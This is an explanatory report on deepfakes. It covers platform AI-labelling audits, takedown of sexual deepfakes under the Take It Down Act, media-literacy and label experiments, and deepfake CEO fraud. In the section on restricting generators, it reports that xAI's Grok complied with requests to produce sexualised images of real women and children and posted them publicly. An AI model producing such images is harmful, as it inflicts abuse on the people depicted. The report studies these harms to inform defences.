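Technical differences partly explain the gaps in labelling. In March 2026 Instagram apparently read IPTC's metadata field but not C2PA manifests, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Google and OpenAI used different versions of C2PA, so a platform could read one company's records and miss the other's. YouTube's labelling was also inconsistent over time. It labelled all the OpenAI files in March but missed the only OpenAI video in the September test.

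Most of these problems already have a solution on at least one platform. Pinterest read both formats, and TikTok attaches records to the files people download. Rijsbosch and colleagues recommend that other platforms copy such practices. IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms could implement C2PA "tomorrow" if they had the will to prioritise it. His organisation promotes these standards, and "tomorrow" is surely too optimistic, but Meta's conduct supports his point about priorities. Meta sat on C2PA's steering committee while its own generator, Meta AI, apparently added no C2PA record to its files. When Indicator asked Meta, Pinterest and TikTok about its first audit, they did not dispute the findings and described labelling as unfinished work.

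Instagram's improvement between March and September also suggests that priorities mattered, since the necessary techniques already existed in March. The EU and California deadlines fell between the two tests, so legal pressure may have prompted the change, though Instagram may have planned it anyway.

There is little sign that detectors displaced provenance information on the platforms. In 2025, platforms were ignoring most provenance records, but the Washington Post reported that they had not widely deployed detectors that look for traces either. Pinterest, which came first or joint first in both of Indicator's audits, uses both trained classifiers and metadata, according to its help pages as quoted in *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

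Platforms are turning to automated detection partly because provenance records and creators' own disclosures leave so much unlabelled. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026, and the share of labelled posts rose sharply among videos uploaded from July onwards. X is testing automated labels that give the reason for each flag (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). On December 2, Instagram announced that it would stop recommending people who fail to label realistic AI images and videos (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Instagram admits that its systems will make mistakes and lets creators ask for a review.

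Appeals matter because a photographer can lose an audience when a platform wrongly labels their work as AI. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal such labels. YouTube sensibly lets creators remove a label that its detection system applied, but not one based on more reliable signals.

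## What has reduced sexual deepfake abuse?

In June 2026 the US Justice Department seized two web domains that hosted sexual deepfakes of famous women. The site's landing page carried a notice that the pictures were digitally altered. In the terms of use, the operators invited unhappy celebrities to get in touch, then asked why they felt disadvantaged when nearly every other famous woman was there too. One of the women told investigators that the forged images had caused her psychological harm, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

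The site's visitors knew that the pictures were fake, so neither a detector nor an AI label would have helped the women. The harm came from people making, sharing and viewing the pictures. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews research that links such abuse to isolation, stigma, damaged relationships and lost work. Abusers often publish the victim's name and address as well.

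Proving that a picture is fake helps when an employer or relative believes it is real. But proof doesn't take the picture offline, and people who don't care whether it is real can keep sharing it.

The useful measures of harm are the number of people depicted, the number of copies and the hours each copy stays online. No published count appears to show that the total amount of abuse fell after any law, closure or restriction. There is better evidence on narrower questions, such as whether platforms take down the images that victims report.

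### Taking down a reported image

Li and colleagues tested X's reporting forms with 50 posts. They generated nude pictures of five women who do not exist, and used facial recognition and reverse image search to check that none resembled a real person. They posted each picture once from each of ten new accounts. Then, posing as the women, they reported half the posts as non-consensual nudity and half as copyright infringement, keeping the two messages as similar as X's forms allowed.

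| | Reported as copyright infringement | Reported as non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Posts X removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average | None removed |
| Posting accounts X suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |

X was clearly able to find and remove such pictures within a day. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law, requires platforms to act promptly on a valid copyright notice, while the nudity policy was only X's own rule. On paper the policy was harsher, since anyone who first posted such an image was to be suspended immediately and permanently.

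None of the 25 reports brought a reply or removal in three weeks, which is a bad result even though the true removal rate could have been as high as 14%. A real victim's report might have fared better, because the nudity form asked for official identification, which an invented woman does not have.

Copyright complaints, the method that worked, are hard for real victims to use. The copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it, so a victim rarely owns the rights to a deepfake that someone else made. X also forwards the complaint, including the complainant's name and street address, to the person who posted the image.

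In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026), Li concludes that "legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." One audit of one platform is weak evidence for such a general rule, but Congress had already adopted the same idea.

### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which became law on May 19, 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable adult without consent, or to threaten to do so. It covers both genuine photographs and "digital forgeries." For forgeries of adults, prosecutors must show that the image is not a matter of public concern and that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it.

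Since May 19, 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove nonconsensual intimate images on request. The person pictured, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request with enough information to find the image and a statement of good faith, according to the National Law Review. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm briefing, puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. Platforms do not need a detector to comply, because their duty is the same whether the image is real or synthetic.

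The duty to remove copies addresses another failure that Li and colleagues found. In their preliminary tests, X took down a reported picture but left up an identical one, even when the same account had posted both.

Reporters for Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked 16 platforms and app stores three times in the week before the deadline. They found some way to report a sexual deepfake on all but Apple's App Store. X had added an option that named the Act. But some platforms hid their reporting option under "Adult content", and others accepted reports only from people with an account. Nobody appears to have repeated the X audit since, so it is unknown whether X now removes what victims report.

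Li and colleagues cite research that attention to online content peaks within 30 hours, so even a platform that always meets the 48-hour deadline may often remove a post after most of the people who will ever see it have done so. Removal still matters after that, because a picture that stays up can surface years later when a new employer searches for the victim's name. The victim also has to find the picture, document it, report it, check that it has gone and start again when it appears on another site.

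The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the platform duties, has mostly sent letters so far. Before the deadline, it reminded twelve large companies of their obligations. The day after the deadline, it warned twelve companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains that victims can complain when a platform misses the 48-hour limit. The agency does not appear to have sued anyone under the Act yet.

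*First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that a court sentenced James Strahler of Ohio to 15 years in prison in September 2026. Strahler had repeatedly sent a woman and her mother threats and AI-made sexual pictures, some of which showed the woman with male relatives. He also made and posted images of local boys. Ohio has no deepfake law, so the Take It Down Act gave prosecutors an offence that the state lacked. But Strahler had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of children, and would probably have gone to prison without the Act. His case is therefore a poor guide to the sentence for publishing a deepfake alone.

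Local police first charged him in January 2025 and released him, but he kept harassing women until federal agents arrested him that June.

### False reports and wrongful removals

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the Act's short deadline, large fines and immunity for good-faith mistakes add up to "shoot first, ask questions never". She expects people to misuse the Act against trans people, sex workers who post their own pictures, and political speech. Donald Trump has told Congress that he intends to use the Act for himself. Copyright law lets the person who posted a file contest its removal, but the Act has no similar procedure.

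A platform that fears fines and faces no penalty for removing too much has little reason to examine removal requests closely. A conscientious platform should reject false requests about ordinary videos, because the Act covers only intimate images. It can also restore a consensual picture that it removed by mistake. That error is less harmful than leaving up a deepfake, because people who have seen a deepfake can't be made to forget it.

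Pfefferkorn also expects uneven enforcement, with little consequence for companies close to the administration, particularly X. That would weaken the law on X, which left up all 25 pictures reported as non-consensual nudity in the audit. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* suggests that companies add Take It Down requests to their transparency reports. Neither side currently has figures on wrongful removals, but if companies published how many requests they received, refused and later reversed, outsiders could see whether such removals were common.

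### Matching shared fingerprints

A victim who gets a picture removed from one platform may find it on another the next day. Fingerprint matching helps platforms find these copies by sharing a code for the picture instead of the picture itself. A program shrinks the image and turns its pattern of light and dark into a string of, say, 256 ones and zeros. A compressed copy produces almost the same string, so a platform can compare each upload's string with a list of shared codes and treat it as a match if only a few positions differ.

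StopNCII, a service for adult victims, has the victim's own device compute a code from the picture, so the picture never leaves the device. Participating companies check uploads against a list of these codes. Police and platforms have long used similar lists against images of child abuse.

Fingerprint matching software works equally well on a deepfake from a new model and on a stolen photograph because, unlike a detector, it doesn't judge whether a picture is synthetic. A platform can't tell from the fingerprint what the picture contains, however, so it should look at a matched picture before acting, in case someone has submitted a news photograph.

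Li and colleagues call matching a partial solution because an abuser can edit the picture until its code no longer matches. An abuser can also generate a new picture in seconds, and the victim must find and submit each one. Matching therefore works much better against strangers who recirculate an old picture than against a determined ex-partner. Meta told Indicator that it was the first company to use the technique against known intimate images of adults, but no independent count of blocked uploads seems to be public.

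Sexual deepfakes are harder to stop on encrypted messaging services. The FTC lists messaging among the services the Act covers, but a company that can't read its users' messages can't compare their pictures with a list. Indicator points out that much of this material moves through private groups and disappearing messages that victims never see. A member of the group can still report it, and the sender still risks prosecution. An app could also check pictures on the sender's phone before encrypting them, but that would mean scanning everyone's private messages, and a government could later ask the company to look for other material. For now, reports from group members are the more realistic remedy, though they depend on someone being willing to report.

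### Closing a site

The largest deepfake pornography site, MrDeepFakes, closed in early May 2025. Its users had uploaded videos and traded custom-made ones since 2018, and researchers had called it "the most prominent and mainstream marketplace" of its kind, according to CBS News' *AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down*. A homepage notice quoted in NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) attributed the closure to data loss and the permanent withdrawal of a "critical service provider". 404 Media could not establish which provider had withdrawn or why (*Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*). The House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier, but it is unclear whether that influenced the provider.

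The closure took the videos and the marketplace offline at once, which no individual victim's request could have done. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) followed three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025 to find out whether the users had moved elsewhere.

They needed an estimate of what would have happened without the closure and the new law. For each section that carried sexual deepfakes, they took sections of the same site devoted to other pornography and found the weighted mixture that best tracked the deepfake section before April 28, 2025, the day of the House vote. If D(t) is the deepfake section's activity in week t, C₁(t) to Cₙ(t) are the activity of the other sections, and the weights w add up to 1, the effect is the gap

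D(t) − [w₁C₁(t) + w₂C₂(t) + … + wₙCₙ(t)]

They then repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if the events had targeted it. A rank of 1 in the table means that no other section differed more from its forecast, relative to how well the forecast had fitted before the events.

| Section | Measure | Average weekly gap | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum A, deepfakes | New posts | +737 | 1 of 27 |
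| Forum A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 |
| Forum B, "AI-generated" | New posts | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Forum B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 |
| Forum B, "Fakes" | New posts | +17 | 23 of 43 |
| Forum B, "Celebrities" | New posts | −65 | 8 of 48 |
| Anonymous forum, requests | New posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on the anonymous forum, 86% were requests for deepfakes, often of a girlfriend, wife, colleague or classmate.

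Activity did not collapse, but the study's stronger claim, that the two events increased it, is doubtful. Activity on Forum A began to diverge from its forecast in mid-March, when a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act came due. The anonymous forum had been offline for eleven days in April. AI tools were also improving throughout the period, which would increase activity in a section for AI pictures but not activity around ordinary pornography, so the forecast would miss that growth.

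Migration is also too small to explain the increase. MrDeepFakes collected 48,734 posts over its life, or about 134 a week if they were spread evenly over seven years. Forum A alone gained more than five times that. Unless MrDeepFakes was much busier at the end, most of the new posts must have come from somewhere else.

The study shows that a closure and a forthcoming law were not enough to reverse the growth. It can't show the Act's current effect, because the observations stopped almost eight months before the platforms' duties began, and the researchers saw no sign of takedowns on any of the three forums.

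Users have moved to other sites after earlier bans and closures. MrDeepFakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also point to two 2018 US laws against sex trafficking, after which two large advertising sites closed. Within months, advertisements and visitors had increased on foreign sites beyond the reach of US law.

The usual objection to national deepfake laws is that operators can work from abroad, and the seizure of June 2026 partly answers it. Italian police alerted American authorities and shared evidence with France under an international cybercrime treaty, and French police arrested a man in Nice whom they accuse of helping to run the site. By the police count, the site showed 14,000 people in roughly 7,000 videos and 300,000 pictures. It had 200,000 accounts and drew 4 million views each month. A month earlier, Dutch authorities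 had taken offline a site on which Strahler had posted pictures of his victims. But these countries cooperate readily, and an operator can work from a country that does not. No one seems to have traced where the seized site's users went.

### Restricting the generator

To make and publish a sexual deepfake, an abuser used to have to find a tool, obtain a photograph of the victim, generate the picture in private and post it somewhere. In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, let its chatbot Grok edit images on X. Anyone could then reply to a woman's photograph with an instruction to undress her, and Grok would post the result under it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made millions of sexualised images of real people, including children, within weeks.

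On January 9, 2026, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok's public account. On January 14 it announced technical restrictions meant to stop Grok from editing images to show real people in revealing clothes. The European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) provides the best independent count since then. X had refused the researchers access to data, so they sampled Grok's public replies from ten accounts of their own between February 19 and March 27, 2026. Of about 2 million conversations, 50,041 contained an image from Grok that they could still retrieve. An openly available AI model flagged 2,643 of these in which a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. The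 share is 2.94% if 57 requests in which users claimed to be the person shown are excluded.

So Grok was still producing these images five to ten weeks after the second restriction. It was probably producing fewer, perhaps far fewer, because a paywall shuts out casual users and so reduces the total number of images. But Fontana and colleagues measured only the share of images that were abusive, not how many there were, and they had no comparable sample from before January. The campaign group had counted sexualised images by its own method, so its count isn't comparable either.

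Their estimate may also be low. In a check of 100 conversations the model had flagged and 100 it had passed, about one of the passed conversations was apparently a real case. At that rate, the model would have missed nearly 500 cases in the whole sample, which would raise the share to about 4%. This figure is very rough because it rests on a single case.

About 81% of the people depicted appeared to be women. Roughly a quarter were classified as private individuals, although the model that classified them was right only about half the time. Many requests were for small changes, such as a shorter hem, sheer fabric or a different pose, and a filter for explicit words will miss most of these.

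Two of the findings suggest simple remedies. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, and 170 repeat users for more than half, so X could have prevented many of them by suspending a handful of accounts, as its own policy provides. The researchers' screening method would also work as a check before publication. It compares the request with the original and edited pictures to determine whether the edit sexualises a real person. It wrongly flagged 1,117 of about 48,500 harmless conversations, or 2.3%, which seems an acceptable error rate for stopping most of the abusive edits. A deepfake detector would not help here, because Grok is already known to have made the image.

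Legislators have begun to regulate the tools used to make sexual deepfakes. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Mike Masnick of Techdirt thinks people should shun such tools but calls the law badly drafted, far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. Techdirt also reports that police have arrested people who used Grok to make sexual images of children, in some cases after X reported them, and that victims are suing xAI.

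The EU has gone furthest. Since December 2, 2026, its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Fines for prohibited practices run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for failing to mark AI output. A company whose whole business is undressing people in photographs has no defence. Regulators will have to decide how good a general-purpose tool's safeguards must be, and a tool where 3% of the images are abusive would be a useful test case. The ban is only days old, so there is no evidence yet of its effect.

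A ban on selling systems that make sexual deepfakes will have least effect on people who run a generator on their own computer, because it can't recall copies they have already downloaded. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 sexual deepfakes from an anonymous forum. One family of freely downloadable models was used to make 43% of the images, and another to make 67% of the videos, with the help of thousands of specialised versions that users shared along with tutorials. About 56% of the people depicted were not celebrities, compared with under 5% in earlier studies, though some of that difference may come from studying a different site. Regulators can still put pressure on the websites that distribute the specialised versions, and police can still prosecute people who post the results.

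## Do media literacy training and AI labels protect viewers?

Media literacy training and AI labels are better suited to fakes that work by deceiving people, such as an invented news photograph or a forged confession, than to sexual deepfakes.

Media literacy covers three skills. The first is spotting visual flaws, such as merged fingers or an impossible shadow. The second is checking the source by finding out who published the picture first and whether anyone reliable confirms it. The third is withholding judgement, which means not believing or sharing something until more is known.

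### Which skill ages

Spotting flaws becomes less reliable as image generators improve. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reports that US adults recognise pictures from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the rate is 54%, close to guessing. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) also found an average of 54% among 165 people who judged deliberately difficult pictures, with little improvement over repeated attempts.

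Macdonald (2026), in *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces*, points out that a software update or a different prompt can remove a telltale flaw. Fakers can also make several pictures and post only the one without obvious mistakes, so viewers may rarely see the errors they were trained to look for.

Checking the source stays useful for longer than looking for visual flaws because it doesn't depend on how the picture looks. It takes time, though, and reliable publishers can be fooled, as when five British news organisations ran AI-made pictures of earthquake damage. Advice to withhold judgement doesn't go out of date, but people who do so with everything they see will also ignore genuine evidence.

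Most of the experiments on synthetic media have nevertheless taught people to spot flaws.

### Five kinds of training compared

The most informative of these experiments is by Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*. They recruited 1,200 Americans and randomly assigned them to a control group or one of five short kinds of training:

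- written tips on five common kinds of error
- the same tips, each illustrated with a flawed AI picture
- a game in which players clicked on the error against the clock
- ten rounds of guessing with immediate feedback
- a paragraph on how image generators work

Everyone then judged 15 pictures, ten of them fake. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 600 new people. The table gives the percentages of fake and real pictures that each group judged correctly right after training, and the average of the two. The average is a simple measure of discernment, on which someone who calls every picture fake scores 50.

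| Training | Fakes | Genuine | Average | Fakes (repeat) | Genuine (repeat) | Average (repeat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 84.0 | 72.7 | 68.5 | 83.3 | 75.9 |
| Written tips | 68.8 | 83.0 | 75.9 | 79.8 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| Illustrated tips | 74.3 | 80.0 | 77.2 | 81.1 | 83.1 | 82.1 |
| Game | 65.7 | 81.4 | 73.5 | 77.7 | 74.8 | 76.3 |
| Feedback | 60.0 | 84.3 | 72.1 | 69.2 | 85.0 | 77.1 |
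| How generators work | 64.5 | 84.0 | 74.2 | 71.8 | 80.2 | 76.0 |

Illustrated tips worked best, raising the share of fakes that people recognised by 13 percentage points in both the first round and the repeat. In the repeat, the game raised it by nine points but lowered recognition of genuine pictures by almost as much. The game had mostly made players more suspicious of pictures in general, which would have looked like success in a test with only fakes.

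Geissler and colleagues conclude that their training did not make people more sceptical of genuine images, but the evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. In the main study, people who had seen the illustrated tips scored four points lower than the control group at recognising genuine pictures, and the data are compatible with anything from a nine-point loss to a one-point gain. In the repeat study there was almost no difference. The loss is probably small, but the main study was not large enough to rule out one that matters.

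Two weeks later, the illustrated-tips group was still five points ahead at identifying fakes, but the gap was no longer statistically significant. In the repeat, the gap was nearly nine points and significant, although by then the group was three points behind at recognizing genuine pictures.

These gains probably overstate what the same tips would do now. The fakes included pictures from DALL-E 3, a 2023 generator, and the examples had mistakes such as a saucer floating below its cup. Participants also knew they were looking for fakes, whereas people seldom look closely in ordinary life. Geissler and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 2% of participants systematically inspected a picture without prompting.

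The effect on sharing was less consistent. In the main study, people who had seen illustrated tips wanted to share 6% of the fakes they recognised, compared with 15% in the control group, but the repeat study found no significant reduction. Every group in the main study still wanted to share about a quarter of the fakes it mistook for real.

Huang and Hu (2025), in *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes*, compared warnings with concrete tips, separately and together, in text, infographics and videos. The tips improved detection. Accuracy was still high in all groups a week later, so the study doesn't show that the effect of the tips lasted longer than that of the warnings. During that week, some participants lost confidence in their ability to spot deepfakes.

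Tips may be more useful to professionals, who have a reason to keep practising. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, a 30-minute session with an expert helped analysts tell real pictures from AI-made ones.

### Training on whole faces

In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) tried to teach people cues that might take longer to become outdated. Generators learn from huge numbers of faces and tend to produce typical ones, so their faces are usually more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive than real ones, but less expressive, distinctive and memorable.

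*Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a study in which 45 participants each completed six blocks of 96 training tasks. In each task, they saw a face, learned whether it was real, and rated it on qualities such as symmetry. When they then judged new faces, all 45 had improved and their average accuracy had nearly doubled. A control group that took the test twice without training ruled out practice as the explanation, and an online replication also worked.

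Dawel's training nearly doubled accuracy, so accuracy can't have started much above 50%. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested 664 people on similar faces. Without training, people of ordinary ability correctly identified only 31% of the fakes, and people with exceptional face recognition skills identified 41%, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Faces Fool Most People, But Photo Training Improves Detection* (2025). Both groups did worse than guessing because untrained viewers tend to take symmetry and good proportions as signs of a real person. Dawel's training may have worked so well because it corrected this consistent mistake.

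It is too early to say whether this skill will last. The faces came from StyleGAN3, a generator that Nvidia released in 2021. Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) says the team does not yet know whether the training works on other AI faces, and is working on making the benefits last. A faker could also use a modern generator to make a crooked, memorable face. The method seems best suited to invented people, such as the owner of a fake dating profile, and probably helps least with deepfakes of real people, which copy a face with all its irregularities.

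### What labels change

Labels require less effort from viewers than training does, because someone else has already judged the picture. A label can state that AI made the picture or warn that the post may mislead. According to the research reviewed in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), both kinds reduce belief in misleading posts, but a label that only mentions AI has little effect on whether people say they would engage with them. Warnings that a post may mislead are better at discouraging sharing.

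An AI label doesn't show whether a claim is true. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment on a representative sample of British adults, found that people thought a text was less accurate when it was labelled as AI-generated. It made no significant difference whether the text argued for one side or presented both.

People may also fail to take in a label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image, with or without a credit or label. Demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little on average, and participants later had trouble remembering where the picture came from.

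Labelling some pictures also affects how people judge the others. In the experiment described in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), labels on AI images made participants more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures. They probably assumed that the platform would have labelled anything false. An AI-made fake that the platform has missed probably gains credibility in the same way, because most viewers can't tell it from a human-made picture. The labels also made participants less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI images.

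### Knowing that a video is fake

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested the effect of a label that is specific, correct and hard to miss. They hired actors and made their own deepfakes so that no participant could have seen the videos before. In one, a fictional official appears to admit on hidden camera that he took a bribe. In another, a fictional vegan influencer appears to confess to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake.

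Without a warning, 86.5% of viewers thought the official was guilty and cited the video as a reason. With the warning, 47.1% did, compared with 10.4% of people who saw a version in which noise drowned out the confession. For the influencer, the warning reduced the share who did so from 87.5% to 56.0%.

Some of these viewers may have doubted the warning. But even among those who said the influencer's video was a deepfake after reading the warning, half relied on the video to conclude that she had eaten meat. The equivalent figure in an earlier experiment with the official was 54%.

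One explanation is that the videos leave an impression that a correction doesn't remove. Another is that participants treated the video as part of a story, in which a confession usually means the character did it. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule out the second explanation.

PsyPost's *deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a similar result from an experiment with altered videos of two real politicians, Nancy Pelosi of the United States and Sybrand Buma of the Netherlands. Viewers found the videos much less believable than genuine ones, but thought less of both politicians after watching.

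*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* tested warnings on a deepfake in which a supposed witness accuses someone of a crime. Giving viewers further reasons to doubt the witness did not make the warning more effective.

### How much protection is left across all fakes

Labels only protect people who see them, so their overall effect depends on how many fakes a platform labels. If L is the share of fakes with a label, the share of viewers who are taken in, averaged over all fakes, is

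L × (share taken in with a label) + (1 − L) × (share taken in without one)

The table applies this to Clark and Lewandowsky's two videos, treating each as if it were typical of all fakes. "Protection" is the fall, in percentage points, compared with no labels.

| Share of fakes labelled | Official: taken in | Official: protection | Influencer: taken in | Influencer: protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
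| None | 86.5% | – | 87.5% | – |
| 15% | 80.6% | 5.9 | 82.8% | 4.7 |
| 50% | 66.8% | 19.7 | 71.8% | 15.8 |
| All | 47.1% | 39.4 | 56.0% | 31.5 |

A label that protects 39 of every 100 viewers who see it protects about 20 of every 100 viewers of fakes when platforms label half of all fakes, and only six when they label 15%. Audits of platforms have found labeling rates between 15% and 50%, some of them at the lower end.

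Even these figures overstate the protection from many social media labels, because participants read the warning before the video began, whereas many labels sit in a description that viewers have to open. If only half of viewers notice the label, the protection halves again, to about three in 100 at the 15% rate.

The extra credibility of unlabelled fakes could cancel what remains. Suppose labels elsewhere make each unlabelled fake u points more convincing. Labels then do more good than harm only if

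L × 39.4 > (1 − L) × u

If a platform labels 15% of its fakes, the harm cancels out the benefit when labelling raises belief in the unlabelled fakes by about seven percentage points. If it labels 50%, belief would have to rise by 39 points, which is impossible here because 86.5% of viewers already believe the unlabelled video. So labelling half of the fakes almost certainly helps users, but labelling 15% might make things slightly worse. Nobody seems to have measured this rise in belief for unlabelled deepfakes in a real feed.

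### Does training breed distrust?

Some evidence supports critics' objection that media literacy training teaches people to doubt everything. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, an experiment with 184 people, a short session raised overall accuracy by 2.8 points compared with the control group, but participants got worse at recognising real faces. Geissler and colleagues discuss a study by Chen and others in which repeated lessons on the flaws in synthetic faces made people call more faces synthetic. Chen attributed this to the lack of real faces in the lessons, which suggests that trainers can reduce the problem by showing both real and synthetic faces.

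The usual reply is that researchers can test for general distrust by measuring discernment, as the averages in the training table do. That is correct, but an average gives fakes and genuine pictures equal weight, and people meet many more genuine ones. If p is the share of pictures that are fake, the illustrated tips in the main study changed the share of correct judgements by about

13p − 4(1 − p)

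points. This is positive only when p is above 4/17, or about 24%. In the experiment, two-thirds of the pictures were fake. In a feed where 2% are, the same training would cause more mistakes than it prevented, if the four-point loss is real. The figures from the repeat, where the loss was only 0.2 points, put the threshold below 2%. Deciding whether these tips help in everyday life would therefore take a larger experiment in which most of the pictures are genuine.

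Mistakenly doubting a stranger's holiday photograph does almost no harm, but doubting genuine footage of a crime could help the person who committed it.

General warnings can also make viewers discount genuine videos. Clark and Lewandowsky showed some viewers a notice saying only that deepfakes exist. It did not make them more likely to think the video was fake, but it reduced their belief in the official's guilt whether the video was fake or genuine. The researchers advise against such warnings altogether. The share of viewers who relied on the video did fall more for the fake (24 percentage points) than for the genuine one (eight), but with about 40 people in each group, that difference could be chance.

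A specific warning does more obvious damage when it is attached to a genuine video. When Clark and Lewandowsky labelled the genuine video of the official as a deepfake, the share of participants who relied on it fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. A platform that mislabels real footage therefore gives a guilty person much of the benefit of calling it fake themselves.

All these results come from surveys. The main evidence on what people do afterwards is a field experiment with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, described in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*. The researchers showed randomly chosen readers how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. These readers became more worried about misinformation, and their trust in news, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung, fell by 0.1 standard deviations. But their daily visits to the newspaper's digital content rose by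 2.5% immediately afterwards. Five months later, subscriber retention was 1.1% higher and cancellations were about a third lower, which implies that the share of subscribers who left fell from roughly 3% to 2%.

So a small rise in distrust led these readers to turn more often to a source they knew, which is close to the skill of checking the source. Whether it would have the same effect on people who don't already read a serious newspaper is less clear, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone believed fewer fakes. The newspaper also took part in a larger trial of about 150,000 subscribers, which ended in October 2025 (*Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption*).

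## What stops deepfake fraud?

Labels on social media can't help an accountant on a private video call with someone who looks like the company's finance chief. The fraudster only has to convince one employee until the money has gone. But the company sets its own payment rules, so it can stop the fraud even if the employee believes the caller.

### From a message to a payment

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. It invited him to a group video conference about confidential transactions. He had doubts at first but took part.

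The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, gives the police's account of the meeting. They believe the fraudsters made it from public footage and recordings of the executive and played it as a recording, so the people it showed could not have answered questions. The fraudsters gave their instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and continued by instant message. The employee sent about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts in 15 transfers. Fortune (2024) reports that he discovered the fraud by checking with head office, and that the company began its inquiries a week after the first contact.

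Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, called the fraud against the firm "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025). The criminals broke into none of Arup's systems, so software that looks for intruders had nothing to find. Greig later used open-source software to make a live deepfake of himself in about 45 minutes, though the result was not very convincing.

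Most of the published cases follow the same five steps.

| Step | What the fraudster does | What could stop the fraud there |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Writes from a new number or a lookalike address | Staff check the number or address |
| Claim of authority | Shows a cloned face or voice | A personal question, a detector, a call to the real person |
| Secrecy and urgency | Demands a non-disclosure agreement and quick action | A rule that confidential deals get the usual checks |
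| Transfer | Has the employee send the money | A call-back, a second approver, a delay |
| Dispersal | Moves the money abroad or into cryptocurrency | Banks and police freeze the accounts |

A deepfake detector helps mainly at the second step. The later checks work the same way whether the fraudster cloned a voice, hired a good mimic or only sent an email.

### Four more attempts

In July 2024 an executive at Ferrari received WhatsApp messages about a big acquisition, apparently from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. Lepido (2024) first reported the incident for Bloomberg in *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question*. The sender used an unfamiliar number and urged the executive to sign a non-disclosure agreement at once. The sender also claimed that Italy's market regulator already knew about the deal, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari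 Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO*. A phone call followed, with an excellent imitation of Vigna's voice. The executive noticed slightly artificial intonation and ended the attempt by asking the caller to name a book that Vigna had recently recommended.

Fortune reports that fraudsters also targeted the advertising group WPP that year. They used a cloned voice and YouTube footage in a Teams meeting set up in the chief executive's name. The company credited the vigilance of its staff, which leaves it unclear whether a clue on the call or a company procedure stopped the fraud.

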